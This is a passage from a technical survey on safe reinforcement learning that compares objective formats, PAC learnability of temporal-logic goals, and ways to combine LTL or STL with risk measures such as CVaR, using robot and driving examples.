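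This needs a separate limit for every state that matters, so an environment with 10,000 states could need 10,000 multipliers. It also needs enough data about each state. A state that the robot reaches in one run out of 100,000 appears about ten times in a million runs, which is too few to estimate a 10% failure rate with any confidence.

### Seventeen ways to specify an objective

The failures described so far depend on particular formats. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 formats for objectives, including discounted rewards, reward machines, LTL and long-run averages. They say that one format can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering of the memoryless policies that the other can. They settle whether this holds for all 289 ordered pairs of formats.

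| Format | An ordering that it cannot produce |
|---|---|
| Discounted reward without memory | Policies that act differently in two states rank above those that act the same in both |
| Discounted reward machine | A policy that never takes a step ranks above all those that take it with any positive probability, which tie |
| LTL formula | Three deterministic policies in strict order, in a deterministic environment |
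| Long-run average without memory | A preference between policies that differ only early in the run |
| Average of any function of the run | Indifference among all policies that reach a certain probability of success |

LTL and long-run averages can both produce the policy ordering that reward machines cannot. This ordering again has a jump at probability zero. LTL is limited because a formula is only true or false, so in a deterministic environment it can sort deterministic policies into at most two groups.

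Nonlinear functions of the return, the discounted total reward of a run, can express different requirements depending on whether the designer applies them before or after averaging over runs. Applying the function to each run's return before averaging makes the format as expressive as an arbitrary function of the whole run, so it can express any LTL formula. This is possible, despite the apparent conflict with the continuity argument, because the designer can choose rewards and a discount factor that give every run a different return, so that the return encodes the entire run. For example, if each visit to the dock earns 1 and γ = 0.1, a robot that docks at steps 0 and 3 and never again has a return of 1.001. A function that outputs 1 if the decimal expansion of the return contains infinitely many ones, and 0 otherwise, then expresses "return to the dock forever".

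The same trick works for the expected-utility limit from Section 2, $\mathbb{E}[g(C)] \le 0$, if $g$ may be any function. But $g$ has to jump between inputs that are arbitrarily close together, so it cannot be continuous. A computer could not evaluate it either, because ordinary floating-point numbers hold about 16 decimal digits, enough for only the first 16 steps of the run. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that finite precision undermines this result in practice.

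If the function instead applies to the expected return, it can express a threshold, such as by assigning 1 to any policy whose expected return is at least 0.5 and 0 to the rest. No average over runs can express this threshold, because it would keep assigning higher values to higher probabilities. However, this format cannot produce some of the orderings that LTL, reward machines and long-run averages can.

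Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the formats is both highly expressive and easy to optimise. Their results need care when applied to constraints, because they concern orderings of policies, while a constraint only divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. They point out that an ordering contains strictly more information than such a division. Two formats can therefore produce different orderings but express the same constraints.

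A function of the expected return has an advantage over an average as an objective, but not as a constraint, because a limit on an average is already a threshold. LTL cannot rank three policies, but this does not matter for a constraint that only has to separate allowed policies from forbidden ones. The reward-machine result carries over to constraints only in part. In its example, only one policy satisfies "never take the step", and a discounted cost with a limit of zero admits the same policy. However, no limit on a discounted cost can express the opposite requirement, that the policy eventually takes the step.

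Several limits together can also express requirements that a single limit cannot. In the example behind the first row of the table, the agent alternates between two states and starts in either with equal probability. It can turn left or right in each state, and it should turn left in one, no matter which, and right in the other. A single limit on a discounted cost cannot separate the two acceptable deterministic policies from the two unacceptable ones, because both pairs have the same average cost. Two limits can separate them by capping the discounted shares of left turns and of right turns at half each, which rules out both policies that always turn the same way. Some randomised policies also pass, such as tossing a coin at each turn. Miura (2023), cited by Subramani and colleagues, gives exact conditions under which limits on several rewards can describe a set of acceptable policies, and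 shows that they cannot describe every such set.

The comparison also covers only memoryless policies, although earlier sections showed that constraints often require memory. When policies can use their history, the negative results still hold, but some of the positive results do not.

### What an agent can learn from finite data

Even when a format expresses a requirement exactly, it may be impossible to guarantee that an agent can learn a good policy for it. The usual guarantee is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which requires the agent to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The number of samples can depend on the required accuracy and confidence and on the size of the environment, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

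Littman and colleagues give an example in which no such number exists. An agent must stay in good states forever and chooses between two actions. One keeps it in a good state with probability $p_1$ at each step, the other with probability $p_2$. If $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0.999999$, only the first action meets the requirement, because the second is certain to fail eventually. After 10,000 trials of the second action, there is still a 99% chance that the agent has not seen it fail. A nearly correct model of the environment can therefore lead to a policy that is certain to fail, whereas for discounted rewards it leads to a nearly optimal policy.

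Alur and colleagues turn this idea into a proof that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for all safety properties. Suppose a robot can stay in one warehouse corridor or move permanently to another. In one version of the warehouse, the first corridor is safe and the second has a tiny chance of an accident at each step. In the other version, the second corridor is safe and the first has the tiny chance of an accident. However many samples an algorithm needs for its guarantee, accidents can be so rare that the samples probably contain none. With 10,000 samples and a chance of 0.00001 per step, the samples contain no accident at least 90% of the time. The data then look the same in both versions, but any policy that is nearly optimal in one is far from optimal in the other.

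The same pair of warehouses shows that no algorithm is guaranteed to find a policy that meets a safety constraint after a fixed number of samples. If the constraint is to stay safe forever with probability at least 0.6, each version has a policy that meets it, but any such policy stays safe forever with probability at most 0.4 in the other version. An undiscounted cost expresses this requirement exactly, but using one does not remove the problem. The proof extends to reachability properties and long-run averages.

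At about the same time, Yang, Littman and Carbin fully settled the question for LTL. By Alur and colleagues' summary, a PAC algorithm exists for a formula if and only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning that whether a run satisfies it can always be determined within some fixed number of steps. This is the same as the continuity condition, and it excludes "always", "eventually" and "infinitely often" over endless runs, apart from trivial cases.

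For objectives in general, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, although some objectives that are not uniformly continuous are learnable too. Their algorithm cuts each run off after $H$ steps, treats the history so far as the state, and gives the entire reward at the end, which produces a finite problem that existing algorithms can solve.

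A guarantee of this kind may be far from practical. With 40 state-action pairs and a horizon of 917 steps, the number of possible histories has about 1,470 digits. A discounted reward machine needs much less because its state summarises the history. The theorem also covers methods that replace an LTL formula with a discounted approximation. Yang, Littman and Carbin show that the approximation is learnable when its discount factors are fixed, but it matches the original formula only in a limit that the factors never reach.

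*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems. With no deadline for learning, its policies approach the optimum for any LTL formula as training continues. However, the user can never tell from the number of samples alone how good the current policy is.

### Finite horizons and known probabilities

Real robots do not run forever. If an episode lasts a fixed number of steps, every formula is finitary, so the agent can learn it and an undiscounted cost can express it. Fixing the episode length works well for safety properties. With a 0.000001 chance of an accident at each step, a run of 1,000 steps has an accident with probability 0.1%, so the operator can accept the corridor without knowing whether the true chance is zero. A million steps would raise the probability to 63%. Testing is also manageable because 299 independent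 runs without an accident give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs have one. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on their length, but the total number of steps grows in proportion to it.

Over a finite episode, the recurrence requirement $\Box\Diamond\,\text{dock}$ means only that the robot must end at the dock, because at the last step "eventually at the dock" can hold only if the robot is already there. A robot that first charges at the final step therefore satisfies it, even though a robot that charges every hour violates it if the episode ends when the robot is one step from the dock. An operator who wants regular charging has to choose an interval, such as at least one visit in every 100 steps. This is a safety property with a deadline, which a monitor can check by counting steps. It is stricter than the original formula, which would have allowed a robot to take 101 steps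 between visits.

Another reply is to assume a known lower bound $p_{\min}$ on every nonzero transition probability, so that the learner can tell rare transitions from impossible ones. If $p_{\min} = 0.01$, the learner can rule out a transition with 95% confidence after 299 trials of an action without seeing it. Alur and colleagues cite algorithms with PAC guarantees under this assumption. They also cite one with such guarantees for LTL when the learner knows which transitions are possible.

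The number of trials needed is manageable when $p_{\min}$ is moderate. An environment with 10,000 states and four actions has 40,000 state-action combinations. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.01, the robot needs about 1,350 trials of each combination, or 54 million in all, to keep the total chance of missing a possible event below 5%. If $p_{\min}$ is one in a million, the total rises to more than 500 billion. These figures assume at most one such event per combination and exclude the steps the robot needs to reach each state.

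A lower bound also does little to limit waiting times. If the robot must make ten successful moves in a row, each with a probability of 1%, and any failure sends it back to the start, it will eventually succeed with certainty. But the chance per attempt is $10^{-20}$, so at 1,000 attempts per second it would need about three billion years on average. The learner can correctly conclude that the robot meets "eventually reach the dock", but with a wait that long, the conclusion is of no use to the operator.

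The bound may also be wrong. Suppose the designer assumes $p_{\min} = 0.01$, but a worn wheel slips with a probability of one in a million. After 1,350 trials without a slip, the learner treats slipping as impossible and concludes that the robot will stay safe forever. The robot's true chance of staying safe is zero over an endless run but still 99% over the next 10,000 steps, so the mistake matters far less if the operator requires safety only over a stated period.

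## Ways to combine temporal logic with risk constraints

The most direct way to combine a temporal-logic formula with cost limits is to use separate constraints, one on the probability of satisfying the formula and one on each cost. This avoids having to express "return to the dock forever" as a cost, which the previous section showed to be impossible.

### A probability constraint beside the cost limits

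*Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) looks for the policy with the highest discounted reward among those that satisfy an LTL formula with probability 1. The method starts from the product of the environment and an automaton. For the dock requirement, each arrival at the dock is an accepting transition, and a run satisfies the formula if it makes these transitions infinitely often.

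The method then changes the model so that every accepting transition ends the run in a new goal state with some probability, say 10%. A robot that keeps docking is now certain to reach the goal state eventually, while one that docks ten times and then breaks down reaches it with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The requirement "infinitely often with probability 1" therefore becomes "reach the goal state with probability 1". The method cannot handle a required probability of 60%, because the robot that breaks down would pass without ever satisfying the formula.

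The program contains two sets of visit counts, also called occupancy measures. The first, $x(s,a)$, counts expected visits in the changed model without discounting and expresses the formula. The second, $y(s,a)$, counts discounted visits in the original product and gives the reward. Each set alone would lead to a linear program like the one for CMDPs. But both must come from the same policy, so the agent has to choose each action in the same proportion under both:

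$$\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')} = \frac{y(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} y(s,a')}.$$

Kalagarla and colleagues replace this nonlinear equation with a binary variable for each state and action. At most one of these variables can be 1 in each state, and where a variable is 0, both visit counts for that state and action must be zero. The result is a mixed-integer linear program. The designer can add limits on other expected discounted totals, each with its own discount factor and visit counts.

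The yes-or-no variables allow only deterministic policies, which can greatly reduce the return. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it spends packing in a corridor and nothing at the dock, and that it must eventually reach the dock. A deterministic policy without further memory has to leave at once and earns nothing. A policy that leaves with probability 0.0001 at each step is also certain to arrive, and at γ = 0.99 it earns 99. No randomized policy is best, because a smaller positive probability of leaving always earns a little more. Restricting the search to deterministic policies guarantees that an optimum exists, but in this example it earns nothing.

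In the largest test, a robot had to check on a baby repeatedly, return to its charger between checks, avoid a danger zone, and fetch an adult if it disturbed the baby. On a grid of 100 cells, the program had 22,800 yes-or-no variables. The solver needed 46 seconds with a reward of 10 at the baby's cell and 85 minutes with a reward of 50, so the size of a problem does not predict well how long it takes to solve. The method also needs the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have.

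Some formulas do not need the yes-or-no variables. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, study problems whose objective and constraint are both co-safety formulas. They prove that an optimal policy can switch between memoryless policies for the separate formulas, and they find it with an ordinary linear program. Their policies may also randomise.

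All these constraints concern probabilities or averages. A limit on the tail of a cost requires the state to contain the running total as well as the automaton's state. *Control Synthesis against LTL Specifications with Long-Run Visit Proportion Objectives* (2026) does this for a hard budget when planning a path through a known system. It adds the accumulated cost to each product state and removes every state that is over budget. With the accumulated cost in the state and a fixed threshold, a CVaR limit would be one more linear constraint on visit counts. The main obstacle is the size of the problem, since 31 cost levels would increase the warehouse product from Section 7 from 420,000 states to 13 million.

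### Degrees of satisfaction

CVaR adds nothing to a yes-or-no formula, but it becomes informative if the formula has a degree of satisfaction. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) provides one. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, and its temporal operators usually have time windows. The rule "stay at least 1 metre from people for three steps" is

$$\Box_{[0,2]}\,(\text{distance} \ge 1).$$

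The *robustness* $\rho$ of a run measures by how much the run satisfies or violates a temporal logic formula. For the inequality "distance > 1", the robustness at a single step is the distance minus 1. "Always" takes the lowest robustness in its time window, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Robustness |
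|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances in a good run | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | |
| Margins | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Distances in a bad run | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 | |
| Margins | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

According to *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a positive robustness value implies that the run satisfies the formula, and its size reflects how strongly. A robustness of 0.3 means every distance could be up to 0.3 metres shorter without breaking the rule.

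The negative of robustness can serve as a cost, although unlike the costs in earlier sections it can fall below zero. Three robots show what a risk measure adds:

| Robot | Robustness | Chance of breaking the rule | CVaR of −ρ, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes slightly too close | 0.5 in 95% of runs, −0.1 in 5% | 5% | −0.2 |
| Sometimes almost touching | 0.5 in 95% of runs, −0.9 in 5% | 5% | 0.2 |
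| Always barely far enough | 0.02 in every run | 0 | −0.02 |

A limit on the probability of failure treats the first two robots alike. A CVaR limit of 0 accepts the first and rejects the second, which comes within 10 centimetres of people. A CVaR limit of −0.1 rejects the third robot as well, which never breaks the rule but has only 2 centimetres to spare. A CVaR limit of 0 also keeps the chance of breaking the rule at or below δ. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses this property from Section 2 for control.

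A learner can handle this cost much as it handles a cumulative cost. For an "always" formula, it tracks the smallest margin so far instead of a running sum, and at the end of the window it is penalized for the amount by which the cost exceeds the CVaR threshold. Nested formulas require tracking several such values.

### Risk of a whole formula

Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply a risk measure to −ρ for an entire formula. They use this risk to check finished controllers from recorded runs, without assuming a particular distribution, but not for training.

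The lowest-and-highest rules can understate how safe a run is. "The distance is at least 1 metre or less than 1 metre" is always true, but its robustness at 1.2 metres is only 0.2. Lindemann and colleagues prove that these errors are always on the cautious side. For any risk measure that never falls when costs rise, the calculated risk is at least as high as the risk based on how much disturbance the run could actually withstand.

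The experiment ran four neural-network controllers 1,000 times each in the driving simulator CARLA, where they had to keep a car in its lane through two left turns. Of the two controllers that saw the car's full state, one learned by imitating an expert and the other learned a *control barrier function*, which restricts how quickly the car may approach unsafe states. Lower VaR values are better, and negative ones mean that the car satisfies the requirement with some margin.

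| Requirement | Controller | Runs that satisfied it | VaR of −ρ, δ = 0.15 | VaR of −ρ, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 2.25 m of the path | Imitation | 97.5% | −0.17 | 0.46 |
| | Barrier | 86.3% | 0.14 | 1.13 |
| The same, but only after 10 seconds | Imitation | 97.5% | −0.17 | 0.46 |
| | Barrier | 100% | −0.94 | −0.79 |
| Turn back promptly after drifting 1.25 m | Imitation | 100% | −0.58 | −0.13 |
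| | Barrier | 100% | −0.47 | −0.32 |

The VaR figures are upper bounds with 99% confidence. Both controllers met the last requirement in every run, so their success rates don't show which is safer. Imitation looks safer at δ = 0.15 and the barrier controller at δ = 0.05, because imitation has a longer tail of runs that barely succeed. But this formula combines distances with angles, so measuring angles in degrees instead of radians could change the ranking.

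The experiments provide much less information about CVaR. For the imitation controller on the first requirement, the CVaR at δ = 0.15 lay between −2.35 and 1.44. Lindemann and colleagues had clipped all costs to the range from −2.25 to 1.25, so these bounds don't rule out any possible value. By their formula, reducing the upper margin of error from about 1.5 to 0.1 would take about 233,000 runs. They used VaR for the remaining requirements.

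### Risk of single statements

Risk signal temporal logic applies a risk measure to each inequality in a formula separately. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) uses this logic for a robot that represents its uncertain position as a normal distribution. Each inequality becomes a condition on the mean and spread of that distribution, and the usual operators combine these conditions. For example, if the predicted distance to a person has a mean of 1.5 metres, the CVaR of the shortfall below 1 metre at δ = 0.05 is −0.5 plus 2.06 times the standard deviation. The robot passes if the standard deviation is 0.2 metres and fails if it is 0.3.

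Limiting risk separately at each step makes planning easier, but the limits can be too weak or too strict for the whole formula. They are too weak for "always". A robot with a 4% chance of being too close at each of three steps meets a 5% limit every time, but it breaks the rule in 12% of runs if no run contains more than one violation. They can be too strict for "eventually". A robot that passes the dock at either step 5 or step 6, with equal probability, always reaches it, but has only a 50% chance of being there at each of those steps.

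Per-step risk measures miss costs that accumulate within the same run, as Section 2 showed. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own method. An operator who cares about complete runs should therefore apply the risk measure to the whole formula, though this is harder to compute. Recent work on planning and control often applies it at each step instead. Training an agent under both a full LTL formula and CVaR limits on its costs appears largely unexplored.

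### Obligations that fade

Another approach changes the meaning of the temporal operators so that distant events matter less. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) defines discounted LTL, in which each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1 and each run gets a value between 0 and 1.

| Requirement | Value of a run | Example at λ = 0.99 |
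|---|---|---|
| Eventually reach the dock | $\lambda^n$, for a first arrival at step $n$ | 0.37 for step 100 |
| Never enter the aisle | $1-\lambda^m$, for a first entry at step $m$ | 0.63 for step 100 |
| Both | The lower of the two values | 0.37 |

Under discounted LTL, a tiny chance of an accident at each step changes the value only slightly, so the value no longer jumps at probability zero. Discounted LTL therefore allows PAC guarantees, which are impossible for most ordinary LTL formulas (Section 8). At λ = 0.99, the first 459 steps determine the value of any formula to within 0.01.

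Discounting a temporal logic formula can give a positive value to behaviour that the original formula forbids. For example, no run can satisfy "never enter the aisle, and eventually enter it". With a discount factor of λ = 0.99, however, the best run enters the aisle after 69 steps and has a value of 0.5. At λ = 0.999, it enters after 693 steps. A policy therefore needs more memory as λ approaches 1.

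Discounting also defeats the main purpose of the recurrence requirement, which is to make the robot keep docking indefinitely. The requirement's discounted value is 1 minus the highest penalty for any stretch without docking. If both operators have the same λ, a stretch of $m$ steps that starts at step $n$ has a penalty of $\lambda^n(1-\lambda^m)$. For a robot that docks every ten steps from step 0, the first stretch has the highest penalty, 0.086, so the value is 0.914. If this robot breaks down for good after step 1,000, the endless stretch that follows has a penalty of only about 0.00004, so the value does not change.

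If all operators in a formula have the same λ, Alur and colleagues can turn it into a reward machine whose discounted total equals the formula's value in every run. For "eventually reach the dock", the machine gives a reward of $1-\lambda$ at every step from the first arrival at step $n$ onwards, and the discounted rewards add up to $\lambda^n$. For "or", the machine has to follow the higher of two totals. It stores the gap between them and drops the trailing formula once it can no longer catch up, which keeps the memory finite.

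When a formula uses different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In one example, an agent waits in one state for a random time and then decides how long to stay in a second state. The best length of stay depends on the length of the wait, which has no upper limit. Agents can still learn nearly optimal policies for such formulas, but nobody had found an algorithm that computes an exactly optimal one, even from a complete model.

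A lower limit on the expected value of a formula with a single λ is an ordinary CMDP constraint, but the limit is no longer a required success rate. With λ = 0.99, a robot that always reaches the dock at step 11 fails a limit of 0.9 on "eventually reach the dock". Because the value depends on timing, a CVaR limit on 1 minus the value would again add information.

### Obligations that expire

Littman and colleagues made a similar change in 2017 with *geometric LTL* (GLTL). Each operator has a fixed chance $e$ of expiring at every step. "Always stay safe" succeeds if it expires before anything goes wrong. If an accident happens with probability $p$ at each step, and both numbers are small, the chance of success is about

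$$\frac{e}{e+p}.$$

In geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), an "always" constraint expires with probability $e$ at each step. Suppose the agent violates the constraint with probability $p$ at each step. With $e = 0.01$, the probability of satisfying the constraint is 1 for $p = 0$ and 0.9999 for $p = 0.000001$, whereas in ordinary LTL it would drop from 1 to 0. An error of 0.0001 in the estimate of $p$ changes the GLTL probability by at most about 0.01, so the agent can work with an estimated model.

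To train on a GLTL formula, the designer translates it into a small state machine with random transitions for the expiries. In the product of this machine and the environment, the agent's task is to reach an accepting state. The machine needs states to track events but, unlike a monitor for a fixed deadline, it doesn't have to count steps.

For a single operator, expiry and discounting give the same value if $\lambda = 1-e$, but they differ when operators are combined. For example, suppose λ = 0.99 and a run both reaches the dock and enters the aisle 69 steps after the start. Discounted LTL gives "reach the dock and never enter the aisle" a value of about 0.5, because each part has that value and it takes the lower of the two. In GLTL, the two operators expire independently and both parts have to succeed, so the probability is about 0.25. Alur and colleagues also criticise GLTL because the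 meaning of nested operators, which recurrence requirements need, is unclear.

With $e = 0.01$, an obligation lasts 100 steps on average, so choosing $e$ in effect sets a time horizon of random length.

### One goal at a time

If every move has a small chance of ending in a crash, every policy has probability 0 of patrolling a building forever, so a careful robot and a reckless one have the same probability of satisfying an LTL formula that requires endless patrol. *Risk-Averse ω-regular Markov Decision Process Control* (Ehlers, Moarref and Topcu, 2016) keeps the formula but requires the robot to reach the next goal with probability at least $p$, both from the start and from each goal. A run that keeps reaching these goals forever satisfies the formula. The algorithm finds the highest achievable $p$.

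In the main test, a simulated robot moved through a room with obstacles, and each attempt to turn had a 20% chance of failing. The robot had to keep visiting regions on both sides and pass three regions in the middle in a set order. The best policy had a $p$ of 0.89, which guarantees at least a 31% chance of reaching ten goals in a row and an average of at least eight goals before a failure. When two robots had to carry items together without colliding, $p$ was only 0.60, which guarantees an average of at least 1.5 goals before a failure.

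Memory can also improve the guarantee here. In one example, a policy that always makes the same choice at a junction reaches the next goal with probability 0.36. A policy that changes its choice from visit to visit can pair each difficult stretch with an easier one, which raises the guaranteed probability to 0.54.

The simulated robot often circled many times before it had a good angle for a narrow gap, because $p$ does not depend on how long a goal takes. Ehlers and colleagues deliberately left out deadlines, which would force a compromise between speed and safety. Their method also needs a complete model, and they left reinforcement learning and average costs to future work. "Risk-averse" in their title therefore refers to the lowest success probability over all goals, not to the tail of a cost.

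Their condition applies at particular states, as does the recovery requirement in Section 8, which LTL cannot express. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) studies a wider class of such requirements, in which one probability condition can contain another. It adds information to the state so that a requirement on the whole future becomes a set of linear inequalities at each state.

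### Blocking unsafe actions

A designer can also add a filter that blocks any action that could break the safety part of the formula, and have the learner maximise reward subject to the cost limits using the remaining actions. This gives the safety part strict priority over the cost limits. With the two routes from Section 3, for example, a filter that blocks the aisle leaves only the long route, so the robot cannot meet a charge limit of 80. The learner has to train with the filter in place because the filter changes the cost of each route.

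Filters from formal methods usually require a known model or a simplified map of the environment. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL; Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) has the agent learn the filter instead. ACQL translates an STL formula into an automaton and finds the automaton states from which the run can no longer satisfy the formula. The safety rules are the conditions for avoiding those states, and they can change from stage to stage. The remaining transitions supply the agent's next goals.

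The agent then learns two numbers for each action. One is the expected reward. The other, $Q^c$, predicts the lowest safety margin over the rest of the run. Among the actions with $Q^c$ above 0, the agent takes the one with the highest expected reward. If $c$ is the current margin and $Q^c_{\text{next}}$ the prediction for the next step, the training target is

$$\gamma_c \min(c,\,Q^c_{\text{next}}) + (1-\gamma_c)\,c.$$

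For a current margin of 0.8 and a predicted one of −0.4, the target is 0.2 at $\gamma_c = 0.5$ and −0.39 at $\gamma_c = 0.99$. Training gradually raises $\gamma_c$ towards 1, so the agent takes more distant dangers into account as it learns. The agent also learns from failed attempts by treating a place it reached by accident as if it had been the goal.

Manganaris and colleagues tested ACQL on five tasks with three simulated robots, training five agents for each combination. One comparison method, the logical options framework (LOF), trains a separate policy for each goal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step. The table shows the percentage of 1,000-step episodes that succeeded.

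| Task | Method | Point mass | Quadcopter | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | ACQL | 84 | 100 | 99 |
| | LOF | 99 | 99 | 91 |
| Two goals in any order | ACQL | 99 | 93 | 99 |
| | LOF | 100 | 93 | 76 |
| One goal, avoiding an area | ACQL | 100 | 95 | 85 |
| | LOF | 0 | 15 | 9 |
| Two goals, avoiding an area until the first | ACQL | 60 | 98 | 88 |
| | LOF | 0 | 0 | 0 |
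| Endless loop, avoiding an area | ACQL | 63 | 83 | 78 |
| | LOF | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second comparison method used a reward machine and ended each episode at the first violation. It succeeded in 61% of episodes on one task and in less than 4% on every other. Without an area to avoid, LOF does about as well as ACQL on the two simpler robots, so ACQL's main advantage is in handling safety rules. ACQL is not fully reliable, though, as the spread around its 60% success rate is consistent with three agents that always succeeded and two that always failed. For the endless loop, an episode counted as a success if the robot stayed safe and completed at least one loop.

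Replacing the lowest margin with a discounted sum of costs reduced the success rate on tasks with safety rules from 75% to 5%, even with the best of four cost limits. Without relabelling failed attempts, success fell from 92% to 13% across all tasks except the loop. In another test, a robot arm had to reach three points in a cabinet without touching its walls or the table. The trained policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs and then worked on a real arm.

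When outcomes are random, ACQL's constraint can allow actions that are sometimes unsafe, because $Q^c$ is an average. An action whose lowest margin is 0.5 in 90% of runs and −0.9 in the rest has an average of 0.36, so the filter allows it. If the margins were only 1 for safe runs and −1 for unsafe runs, the filter would allow any action that fails less than half the time. In the first example, the CVaR of the negated margin at δ = 0.1 would be 0.9, so a limit of 0 would block the action.

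*DiffCVaR* (2026) builds tail risk into an obstacle-avoidance filter by combining CVaR with barrier functions. It trains the agent to adjust how cautious the filter is, because filters with a fixed risk level can become too conservative in dense crowds. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) monitors STL robustness while a learned controller runs and uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that puts error margins around forecasts. Neither the filter nor the error margins limit a cost that builds up over the whole run, such as battery use, so the learner still needs a running total of that cost.
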